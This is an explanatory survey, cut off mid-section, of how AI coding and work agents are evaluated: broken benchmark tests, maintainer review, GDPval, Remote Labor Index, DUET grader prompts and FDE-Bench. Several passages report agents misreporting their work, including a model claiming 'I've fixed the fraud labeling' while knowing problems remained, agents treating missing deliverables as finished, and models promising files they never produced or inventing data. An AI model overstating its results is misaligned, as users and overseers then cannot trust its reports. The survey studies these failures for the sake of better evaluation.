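A coding agent works in a folder of files, so a grader can run what the agent made as well as read its chat messages. Developers usually do this with a test suite, which avoids some of the trouble with answer parsers because it checks how the code behaves instead of searching text for an answer. But an agent can write working code when the user wanted something else, and a test can fail good code over a detail nobody mentioned.

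### Rules that oppose an agent's habits

Coding agents get instructions from several places, including the user's request, the system prompt, tool descriptions and a project file of the team's standing rules, kept with its code. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow such rules during 60 coding jobs, each with several user messages. Every job came with 25 to 35 rules, but only 10 to 27 of them applied in a way that a grader could check. The benchmark scores each of its 256 different rules separately. Each of 12 models did every job three times.

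Huang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues in their formatting tests, first checked what models do by default. They ran tasks without the rule on nine models and counted a behavior as the default if at least five models shared it. Where they lacked this evidence, they mostly relied on labels from earlier in the project.

All 12 models did worse on the rules that opposed the default. They followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the opposing ones. The gap ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.8.

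This comparison understates the difference because the opposing rules make up just over half of the overall score. The average is roughly 72% for the opposing rules and 84% for the remaining rules, a gap of about 12 points. That is much larger than the 4.5 points Gao and colleagues found for one model's formatting habits. Some of the 84% is probably coincidence, though, because the remaining rules include those that match what models do by default.

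Rules about output were the hardest group to follow. Models followed 70.9% of them on average, and no model reached 79%. In one failure, two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule explicitly forbade it. In another, an agent summarised its changes in ordinary prose when a rule required a structured form. Two agents also created the right file, a reusable set of instructions called a skill, but put it in the wrong folder.

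The unwanted documentation resembles case D, where a user asks how to fix a bug and the agent edits the code. In both cases, the agent adds something the user has to review or remove. The prose summary is closer to case A, where the figures are right but the spreadsheet is missing.

Agents broke 23.8% of rules that required an action or set a minimum, and a similar share (20.8%) of rules that forbade an action or set a maximum. Omissions, the first kind of failure, made up 77% of the total, but mainly because most of the rules required something. A grader that only checks whether the requested file exists would therefore miss a common type of error.

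The exact percentages depend heavily on the model judge, GPT-5.2, which helped decide about 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62% of the 116 comparable verdicts, with a kappa of 0.16. The direction of the result is more reliable, because every model also did worse on rules that opposed the default in the 5,013 verdicts that programs made without a model judge.

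### Work that never appeared

Sometimes the agent produces nothing. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* examined failed runs on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks, using three models, each run in two harnesses. Two human panels first labelled 182 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the full set, which is listed as 6,028 runs in the paper's main text and 5,898 in an appendix.

The label "Silent Deliverable" applies when a deliverable is missing and the agent treats the job as finished. If the agent instead announces a next step, such as "I'll now write the file", and stops, the label is "Plan Over Implementation". Neither label applies if the agent admits that the work is incomplete or asks for help.

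A user who reads "I'll now write the file" at the end of a session can tell that the job is unfinished, but if the agent reports success, the user may not find out until they need the file.

The table shows the share of failed runs with a missing deliverable. The developers' own harnesses were Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Terminus-2 works with any company's models and gives them only a command line.

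| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9% | 7.3% |

Overall, about 5% of the failures involved a missing deliverable, and about a quarter involved a wrong factual answer. These are shares of failures on hard tasks, so missing deliverables should be much rarer across all work. GPT-5.4's rate of missing deliverables was more than three times as high in Terminus-2 as in Codex, which suggests that some missing files have more to do with the harness than with the model.

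The two panels agreed fairly well on missing deliverables (kappa 0.66), but there were few cases. One panel found six among the 182 runs, and the other found three of those six. For planning without implementing, one panel found two cases and the other found three (kappa 0.80). The model judge found only one of those, and the paper gives no separate rate for this label because its results combine it with several others.

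A third label, "Wrong Output Schema", is the closest to case C (correct JSON in a code fence). It covers outputs that are at least partly right but have a structure the test can't accept. The two panels together found 15 such outputs. The judge flagged six, and its kappa with the panels' combined labels was only 0.25. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents do the work but deliver it in the wrong form, and it probably misses many such cases.

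Anecdotally, agents also sometimes describe an action instead of taking it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) recounts several months of trying to get useful coding work out of smaller open-weight models. In some sessions, a model described a shell command (an instruction typed to the computer) without running it, or said which tool it would use without using it. Jain doesn't report how often this happened, and the logs are private.

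Jain also found eight outputs in which Gemma 4 tried to call a tool but garbled the format, so the software didn't recognise the call. As when a model only describes a command, the user gets text about an action and no change on the computer. But a garbled call is a formatting error that a better parser might fix, rather than a wrong choice of artifact type. Describing the command may also be the right response, as it could be in case D.

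### Tests that check for things nobody mentioned

Many coding benchmarks give the agent a real bug report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent doesn't see the tests, many of which the project's programmers wrote to check their own solution. A different solution may fix the bug just as well and still fail those tests.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type, has 500 problems that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, covering the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

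- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning they insisted on one particular way of writing the solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for features that the problem description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report is a request for a diagram to show certain type information. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the report. An agent that displays the right information but gives its function another name fails before any test runs.

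One of the wide tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The problem description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. Agents often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult. Faulty tests tend to be more common among these, because an impossible problem looks just like a very hard one. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and 49 of them have tests that are too narrow. The true figures could be higher, since the audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably.

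OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249. The engineers listed tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

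Other benchmarks have this problem too. The Harbor researchers started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, and 14 experienced reviewers checked the remaining tasks. They rejected about a third of the hardest candidates across more than 30 benchmarks as broken.

In one rejected task from SWE-bench Pro, the tests check for specific `data-testid` strings, which are labels programmers attach to parts of a web page so that tests can find them. They also require log messages in a specific format. The instructions give neither the strings nor the format, so an agent can build a working page and still fail the tests.

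CRustBench has agents translate programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Its tests require a fixed interface, meaning the function names, inputs and outputs that other code uses. A correct and memory-safe translation fails these tests if its interface differs from the reference solution's.

A fixed interface can be a reasonable requirement. If other programs already call those functions, code with a different interface is useless to them, just as fenced JSON is useless to the strict program in case C. But the request in case C said what the program needed. An agent that has to guess an interface isn't ignoring an instruction when it guesses wrong.

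Another rejected task raises the question in case D. It comes from the multilingual version of SWE-bench and gives the agent a raw bug report, with headings such as "Expected behavior", but never asks it to do anything. The tests check for a bug fix. Most programmers would probably assume that a fix was wanted, though replying with a diagnosis would also be defensible.

People find it hard to agree on when a test is at fault. Harbor's two panels could also blame a failure on a requirement missing from the instructions. One did so in 16 of the 182 runs and the other in 34, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.32). The researchers don't report how often the reviewers who rejected a third of the hard tasks agreed.

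A strict check on form can also reject work before anyone examines its substance. In Jain's experiments, a small model wrote code for a larger one to inspect and apply, and a program first checked that the code kept the original interface. The program rejected 36 submissions solely because the small model had removed the leading underscore from a parameter's name. The tasks were in TypeScript, where callers don't use parameter names, so the change normally doesn't affect them. When Jain dropped this rule and ran the hidden tests, 19 of the 36 passed and 17 failed, so the naming error was almost useless for predicting whether the code worked.

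### Working code that maintainers would reject

Passing the tests doesn't make code ready to use. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They consider whether a change works, is readable, has its own tests and fits the rest of the project.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with manual review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the projects' tests, but a manual review found that none was ready to merge. Even the passing attempts had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation or untidy formatting. METR estimated that a person would need just under half an hour on average to fix a passing attempt. With only 18 tasks, the 38% figure has a margin of error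 of nearly 20 percentage points.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a later, larger study of pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those 47.

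METR adjusted for that 68% baseline by dividing each acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, for example, the adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated test score.

The agents had only one try, while human contributors can usually revise a change after the maintainer comments. The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer agents may do better. Still, the gap is unlikely to be due entirely to fussy reviewers, because the same people judged the human changes.

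These agents chose the right artifact type, since the projects wanted a code change and got one. But the change didn't serve its purpose, much like the ordinary PDF in case E that colleagues can't easily edit. A maintainer may also refuse to merge a change when the agent did follow its instructions. Some of a maintainer's standards are written down or obvious from the surrounding code, while others are personal preferences that an agent couldn't have known.

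### Graders that read the whole session

Test suites are particularly unsuited to cases B and D. In case B, where a user asks for a script to rename files, a test that checks only the file names passes an agent that renamed the files itself instead of writing the script. In case D, a test suite passes an agent that edits the code uninvited and fails one that only answers the question. To score either case properly, a grader has to compare the request with what the agent did.

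*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader of this kind. Senior software engineers wrote 60 deliberately vague requests, such as "Make this faster", most of them about private code that real companies use. The grader, GPT-6 Sol running as an agent, reads the full session, including the final report, inspects and runs the code, and can sometimes open the finished application in a browser. It is also given any test results, but only as evidence.

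Each task has a hidden rubric, with 1,287 criteria across the benchmark. To pass, an attempt must meet all of its rubric's criteria in the two most serious categories. More than half of the 374 criteria in those categories cover things other than whether the code works, such as checking the work, pointing out risks and reporting truthfully.

In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation among several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built it, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had come across the relevant code while working. The rubric rewards pointing this out and asking what the user needs, whereas grading with a test suite could easily have given the new version full marks.

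In another task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Opus repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" even though it knew problems remained, and it failed the task. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and the checks it had added, and explained what it couldn't fix without the real data. The report is part of the deliverable because the user will rely on it to decide whether to trust the labels.

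Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate in November 2026, at 52.2%, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6% and Opus 5.5 at 46.1%. With 60 tasks, the differences among these three could be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol came next at 33.9%. An attempt fails if it misses one serious criterion, so a low pass rate doesn't mean most of the code was bad.

The grader's judgement seems reasonable, but the evidence is limited. On five tasks, two engineers agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts. Three candidate grader models, which didn't include GPT-6 Sol, agreed with the first engineer on 85% or 86%. The engineers saw the models' verdict whenever all three models agreed, which may have raised the agreement. When choosing the better of two attempts, the three models matched the first engineer on 14, 13 and 9 of 15 pairs, and the second engineer matched the first on 14.

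The FrontierCode benchmark is narrower because it grades only the code change. According to Heiner and colleagues, maintainers write its criteria, which cover correctness, scope, style and code quality, and a change that misses any essential criterion scores zero. These criteria would catch an agent that edited too much, but not one that falsely claimed to have run a test.

*sudo L7* offers only limited evidence about artifact types. Of its 60 tasks, 56 involve building, fixing or restructuring code, though the best response to a few of these is to write no code. Agents also can't get answers during an attempt, so one that wants to ask a question before coding can do so only in its final report, which ends the attempt.

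### What a pass or a fail can show

A failed test is weak evidence that an agent ignored its instructions, at least on hard problems. More than half of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit were faulty, so someone has to read the test before blaming the agent. A missing file is clearer evidence if the task specified where to put it and the harness allowed the agent to save it.

A passing result can also be misleading. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time OpenAI estimated that 30% of its tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored about 70%, so by that estimate the leading model passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. In others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding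 code.

A model that passes a test may also have remembered the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. It passed because it knew how the real programmers had solved the problem, so the pass isn't evidence that it would follow a new user's instructions.

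Even on a fair test of a new task, an agent may pass only because it usually produces that type of output anyway. The best check would be to run the same job with and without the instruction. Suppose an agent writes a script in 90 of 100 runs when the user asks for a script to rename files, and in 85 of 100 runs when the user just wants the files renamed. It would pass 90% of the tests that ask for a script, even though the instruction hardly affects what it does. Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule in order to label their rules, but they didn't calculate the difference between the two rates for each model.

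## Professional work graded as finished files

Developers can run tests on code, but not on a legal memo, a slide deck or a floor plan. To evaluate work like this, researchers usually ask people to open the finished files and judge them. In one large evaluation from October 2025, experts judged whether they preferred the AI's files to a professional's. In another from the same month, evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's files.

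### GDPval: which file would an expert prefer?

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write test tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional made in response. Making the deliverable took about seven hours on average.

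Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from the AI and the professional, averaging over an hour per comparison. They could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok's deliverables occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons on the public tasks.

To find out why models lost, the researchers grouped the experts' written reasons. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 had the fewest instruction-following problems and lost mainly over formatting. Inaccuracy wasn't the main reason for any of the four, although all of them sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Each loss got at most one label, so a slide deck with both clipped text and a wrong total would count only once.

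Gemini and Grok often failed to provide deliverables they had promised, or used the wrong format. These failures resemble case A, where the user asks for a spreadsheet and gets a table in the chat. Some of the difference between models may come from their tools. The researchers ran Claude through its own app to use its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models a code interpreter with extra software for making files.

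A longer prompt prevented many of GPT-5's formatting errors. Before the change, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers' new prompt told the model to convert each file to images and look at them before submitting, and to put anything the user had asked for in a file, "NOT purely in the deliverable text", which rules out case A. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt changed many things at once, so the gain from any single instruction is unknown.

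In another experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as how to format the deliverable and where to find data. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers removed several kinds of information together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the formatting details mattered.

### Agreement among the experts

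Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison 1 if the grader preferred the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ is the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time by this measure. Two graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%, so even experienced professionals often disagreed about which file was better.

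An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only 5 points less often than the experts agreed with one another. It was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, probably because models tend to favor their own output. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably. One reason was that it lacked some fonts, so certain files rendered differently than they would on the client's computer.

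Work that loses in GDPval may still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In about 23% of the ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a client who saw only GPT-5's version might have been satisfied.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

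*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses an acceptance test instead. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers who had already completed them for pay. They include architecture, product design, video and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats the evaluators can open.

Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. To pass, the agent's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be something "a reasonable client" would accept. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that a deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

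In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Mazeika and colleagues also classified the faults in the 2025 deliverables, using roughly 400 evaluations:

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
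|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

These are shares of all deliverables, not only the failed ones, but the difference is small because almost all of them failed. A deliverable can have several faults, so the rows add up to more than 100%. Somewhere between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete, corrupted or both.

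Readers can't tell from the table how often agents chose the wrong artifact type. The researchers count empty files and incorrect or unusable formats together with corrupted files. The "incomplete" category includes missing source files, which are a problem of form, but also videos that ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The breakdown covers agents from 2025, so it can't explain why Fable 5.2 fell short on 58.7% of projects.

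The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more often than GDPval's experts, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so we would learn much more about the test from agreement on newer agents' work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as deliverables become more complex. When their evaluators chose between two agents' work, with ties allowed, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

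### "Judge the file, not the intent"

In both evaluations, people decide how much a missing or badly formatted file matters, but automated graders need a rule. *DUET*, released in October 2026, shows what rules a model writes when it has to grade files. It uses one agent to solve tasks, a second to grade the work, and a third that alternates between rewriting the solver's prompt and the grader's. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 played all three roles, and the grader's prompt started out empty.

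One set of tasks came from SpreadsheetBench, in which an agent edits an existing Excel workbook. The grader prompt that emerged for these tasks includes the instruction "Judge the file, not the intent". An agent may work out the right values but then ask a question instead of editing the workbook. If the user's intent was clear, the grader must treat this as a failure at the core of the task, "however good the analysis". It can give credit for asking only when the request has no single reasonable interpretation.

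In case A, the chat table would score 1 to 3 out of 10 under this rule, the range for runs that make no effective change to the workbook, even though its figures are correct.

The same procedure produced different rules for other tasks. For GDPval tasks that call for a workbook, the grader's prompt sets the score at 0 if the agent saved no workbook, so case A would do even worse. But the scoring is more lenient when the agent couldn't have made the requested file type. This agent can only use Excel, so if the task also calls for a PDF, the grader looks for the best available substitute, such as a sheet laid out for printing. The agent can still get 7 or 8 points without a secondary PDF.

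A third automated grader scored written answers to financial questions. Its prompt contains instructions not to expect a spreadsheet and not to reward or penalize the medium. If it graded case A, the table would lose no points for being in the chat.

"Judge the file, not the intent" is therefore a rule for a setting in which the workbook is the whole job. SpreadsheetBench checks only whether certain cells match a reference workbook, so an agent that learns from such tasks has little reason to produce anything else. The editing agent's prompt shows the effect. If a user asks how to write a macro (a small program that runs inside Excel), the agent must make the change in the workbook itself. It may add the macro's code to its reply, but supplying only the code counts as a failed run.

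This requires the agent to make the mistake in case B, where the user asks for a script and the agent does the job itself. It also settles case D, where the user asks how to do something, in favor of editing the file. That may suit many people who post spreadsheet questions, but someone who wanted the macro for next month's workbook gets this month's workbook edited, and the benchmark can't detect the problem.

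### What the learned prompts achieved

The table gives the results before and after *DUET* rewrote the prompts. The agent's score is accuracy for SpreadsheetBench, the win rate against a professional's files for GDPval, and an average rubric score for the financial questions. The grader's score is how often it agrees with the benchmark's own evaluator about which of two outputs is better, and guessing would give about 50%.

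| Tasks | Agent before | Agent after | Grader before | Grader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6% | 84.7% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| GDPval workbooks | 47.6% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| Financial questions | 92.8% | 96.5% | 67.9% | 75.0% |

The agent improved a lot on SpreadsheetBench, but the strict grading rule probably contributed little to that gain. Another method, which improved only the agent's prompt and left the grader unchanged, reached 82.8%. The SpreadsheetBench grader improved by only 0.9 points, less than the variation between repeated experiments. The researchers suggest that the first version of the grader could already recognize the clear passes and failures in this test, but that explanation doesn't fit well with a starting score of only 72%.

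The GDPval grader improved more, on a test directly about form. The researchers chose 34 pairs of workbooks in which the worse one looked more complete because it had more filled and styled cells. The new prompt tells the grader to open the file, recalculate the key figures and treat the agent's summary as a claim to check. With so few pairs and a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs, the size of the gain is uncertain.

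The GDPval row is also a later result for that benchmark, though it is weak evidence of progress since 2025. Claude Opus 4.8's starting win rate matches Opus 4.1's original 47.6%, but the figures aren't comparable because *DUET* used 49 test tasks that call for a workbook, an agent that could work only in Excel, and an automated grader instead of experts.

### FDE-Bench: the agent names its final file

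An agent that works for hours can leave drafts, backups and several versions of its answer in a folder, so the grader has to decide which one to score. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets detailed rules for this choice. Its 49 cases come from real customer projects in areas such as delivery routing, factory scheduling and sales forecasting. The name refers to forward-deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to find out what they need.

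Li and colleagues don't require a particular file format from the agent. A second model, the extractor, converts the agent's file into a form the scoring program can read. Up to five models do this separately, and a score counts only if at least three of them reach it.

The extractor must convert the file that the agent's own summary identifies as the deliverable, even if another file would score better. If an agent saves two budgets and names the second as final, the extractor has to use the second, even if only the first has the right total. A client would open the file the agent pointed to, and a grader that searched the folder for the best version would be doing part of the agent's job.

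There are two exceptions. If the named file is incomplete or contradicts itself, the extractor uses the most recent complete version that passed the agent's own checks, and records the result as partial. If several files contain the same decisions, it uses the most precise one, even when the agent named another. For example, it would use a file with exact times over one that cut them to whole minutes. The second exception is more generous than real life, where a client who opened the less precise file would have to work with it.

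The extractor may rename files and columns, rearrange a table or change its encoding. It may not adjust a value to bring it within a permitted margin, remove rows that look wrong, or write extra code to make an incompatible program work. It may correct a name the agent used only if the task didn't say how to name the item and there is only one possible match.

The individual rules distinguish edits that change how the file presents the agent's decisions from edits that change the decisions themselves. This distinction is more useful than Li and colleagues' summary, which says that an edit that would change the score isn't a matter of format. Taken literally, the summary can't be right, because renaming a column can turn an unreadable file into a passing one.

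*FDE-Bench* requires a file but is lenient about its type. In case A, if the table existed only in the chat, the extractor would have no file to convert and would have to report a failure. When an agent stops without a deliverable, though, some versions of the test software first remind it, up to three times, to write the files. If the agent had saved the table as a plain text file, the extractor could convert it without lowering the score.

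It also treats clarifying questions very differently from *DUET*'s spreadsheet grader. The main prompt tells agents to settle open points with a simulated customer before coding, and describes acting on an unconfirmed guess as a failure even when the guess is right. The difference makes sense because Li and colleagues kept only cases where the request and data leave out something important.

### Failures that remain after the format is fixed

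Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each case. A score of 1 means that an attempt matched the solution the real customer accepted. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest average score, 0.551. Qwen3.8-Max in the OpenHands harness had the highest share of attempts that matched or beat the accepted solution, at 6.12%.

Of the 2,646 attempts, 548 scored zero, all with a complete deliverable. In 78.5% of these, the solution broke one of the customer's rules or wasn't feasible. Only eight (1.5%) failed because the output had the wrong structure. The agents' main difficulty was therefore the work itself, though the low figure isn't evidence that they nearly always chose a suitable format, because the extractor had already repaired many differences.

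Scores were much higher when more information was available. In 20 of the cases, eight of the combinations averaged between 0.12 and 0.20 when nobody could answer questions, between 0.29 and 0.60 with the simulated customer, and between 0.45 and 0.79 when they had all the business information from the start.

The extraction seems mostly reliable. Two experts checked 120 attempts, a sample weighted toward difficult ones, and judged 93% and 91% of the extractions they could assess to be faithful to the agent's file. After adjusting for this weighting, Li and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 97.9%.

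### Should a missing file mean a zero?

The best argument for strict grading is that clients can use only what they receive. In one *FDE-Bench* case, an agent planned stock deliveries for 73 shops. It correctly asked whether it had to use stock from the same city before buying from suppliers. Its plan passed its own check, but included buying an item from a supplier while the local warehouse still held 327 units. A grader that gave credit for understanding the rule would have rewarded a plan that broke it. Strict grading also protects against persuasive replies, such as those in GDPval where Gemini and Grok promised deliverables they never produced.

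The argument against giving a missing file a zero is that the score looks the same as a zero for not knowing how to do the work. GPT-5's score on GDPval rose 5 points with a better prompt and no change to the model, so its original score understated what it could do. A developer who saw only the original score might have tried to improve the model's knowledge of accounting instead of getting it to check its own slides.

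Treating every rejection as a total loss also distorts estimates of how useful a model is. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

$M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the time a professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, $R$ was 109 minutes, $w$ was 0.39 and $H$ was 404 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, so using the model made the work only 1.12 times as fast. Suppose that a quarter of the rejected deliverables had the right content in the wrong artifact type, and that converting each one took 20 minutes. The total would fall to about 301 minutes, making the work 1.34 times as fast. The quarter and the 20 minutes are invented, but a difference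 of this size would make conversion loss worth measuring separately.

The two arguments address different needs. A client deciding whether to rely on an agent unattended needs the strict score, because nobody will be there to ask for the missing file. A developer trying to improve the agent needs to know whether it could have made the file. The reminder in *FDE-Bench* suggests an easy way to find out. A grader could record the strict score first, then tell the agent that the spreadsheet is missing and score whatever it produces next. If the agent produces a correct file within a minute, it was able to make the file and only failed to deliver it. If it produces no file, the cause may be the model or the harness, and running the same model with different tools would help show which.

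## Follow, substitute, deliver both or ask: how assistants should choose

A grader can remind an agent about a missing file and see what it does next. An assistant working for a real user has to choose what to deliver before anyone complains. In case E, where a user asks for a PDF of a budget "so my team can edit the figures", it has four options:

- follow the wording and send an ordinary PDF
- substitute a spreadsheet
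- deliver both files
- ask which one the user wants

The best option depends on how likely each reading of the request is and how much trouble a mistake would cause.

### An illustrative cost model

The numbers in this model are invented, and only show how the reasoning works. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the user would rather have the spreadsheet, which serves the purpose, and a 0.3 chance that they really want a PDF. Sending only a PDF to someone who wanted a spreadsheet costs 10, in any unit of trouble. Sending only a spreadsheet to someone who wanted a PDF costs 20, because the assistant has also ignored a clear instruction. Delivering both costs 2, since the user has an extra file to deal with, and asking costs 3. The expected costs are then

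$$\text{follow} = 0.7 \times 10 = 7 \qquad \text{substitute} = 0.3 \times 20 = 6 \qquad \text{both} = 2 \qquad \text{ask} = 3$$

Delivering both has the lowest expected loss, followed by asking. Substituting has a slightly lower expected loss than following the wording, but only if the chance that the user wants the spreadsheet is above two-thirds. At 0.6, the expected loss is 6 for following and 8 for substituting. An assistant can rarely estimate this chance precisely enough to tell 0.6 from 0.7, so such a small margin is a poor reason to override an instruction.

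*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions. The value of a question is how much better the assistant expects to do after hearing the answer than by acting now, and the assistant should ask only if that value exceeds the burden on the user. If the assistant can send only one file, acting now has an expected loss of at least 6. A clear answer reduces that loss to zero, so the question is worth 6, which exceeds the burden of 3. If the assistant can send both files, acting now has an expected loss of only 2, so the question isn't worth asking.

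Dong and colleagues had two language models estimate these values in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence was high enough. But the researchers set the stakes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An assistant usually has to guess how much a user would mind getting the wrong file.

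### When delivering both is impossible

An agent can't both rename a user's files and leave them unchanged. Suppose it keeps no record of the old names, so that renaming the files against the user's wishes carries a loss of 100 instead of 20. In case B, renaming the files instead of writing the script then has an expected loss of 30, and asking is the best option. If nobody can answer, the agent should follow the wording of the request and write the script.

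When a program reads the output, the assistant has fewer options. An extra sentence, a second version or a question would stop a strict program from loading the data. A program can use only what its developer specified, so a chance of 0.05 is more realistic than the earlier 0.7. At 0.7, the assistant would have to choose between a loss of 7 and a loss of 6.

| Response | Case E | Action that can't be undone | Strict program |
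|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the wording | 7 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Substitute | 6 | 30 | 19 |
| Deliver both | 2 | impossible | impossible |
| Ask | 3 | 3 | impossible |

In the table, asking means asking before starting work. In case B, the assistant can also write the script and then offer to run it. This is better than only asking, because a user who wanted just the script already has it, and one who wanted the files renamed only has to say yes.

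### Telling the user about a substitution

An assistant that substitutes one type for another should say so at the start of its reply. It could write, "I made this an Excel file instead of a PDF so your team can edit the figures. I can export a PDF too." The user then knows what changed, why, and how to get what they asked for.

Without such a note, the user might discover the substitution only after forwarding the file to someone who can't accept it. If the note reduces the inconvenience of a wrong substitution from 20 to 8, the expected inconvenience falls from 6 to 2.4, which is less than that of asking. A note can also help when the assistant follows the request's wording, such as by warning that an ordinary PDF is hard to edit.

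American sales law has a similar rule. A seller who responds to an order by shipping the wrong goods has normally both accepted the order and broken the contract. The seller avoids this by promptly telling the buyer that the shipment is only an accommodation, which the buyer can refuse.

Disclosure doesn't help much after an irreversible action. It is also awkward when a program reads the output, because adding a note means the output is no longer bare JSON. The assistant would have to put the note in a log or in a field the program already expects.

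### Do agents notice that something is missing?

An assistant can choose sensibly among these options only if it notices the problem. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Agents received either the full report or a shortened version without important details, and could question a simulated user. A good agent would ask only about the shortened reports.

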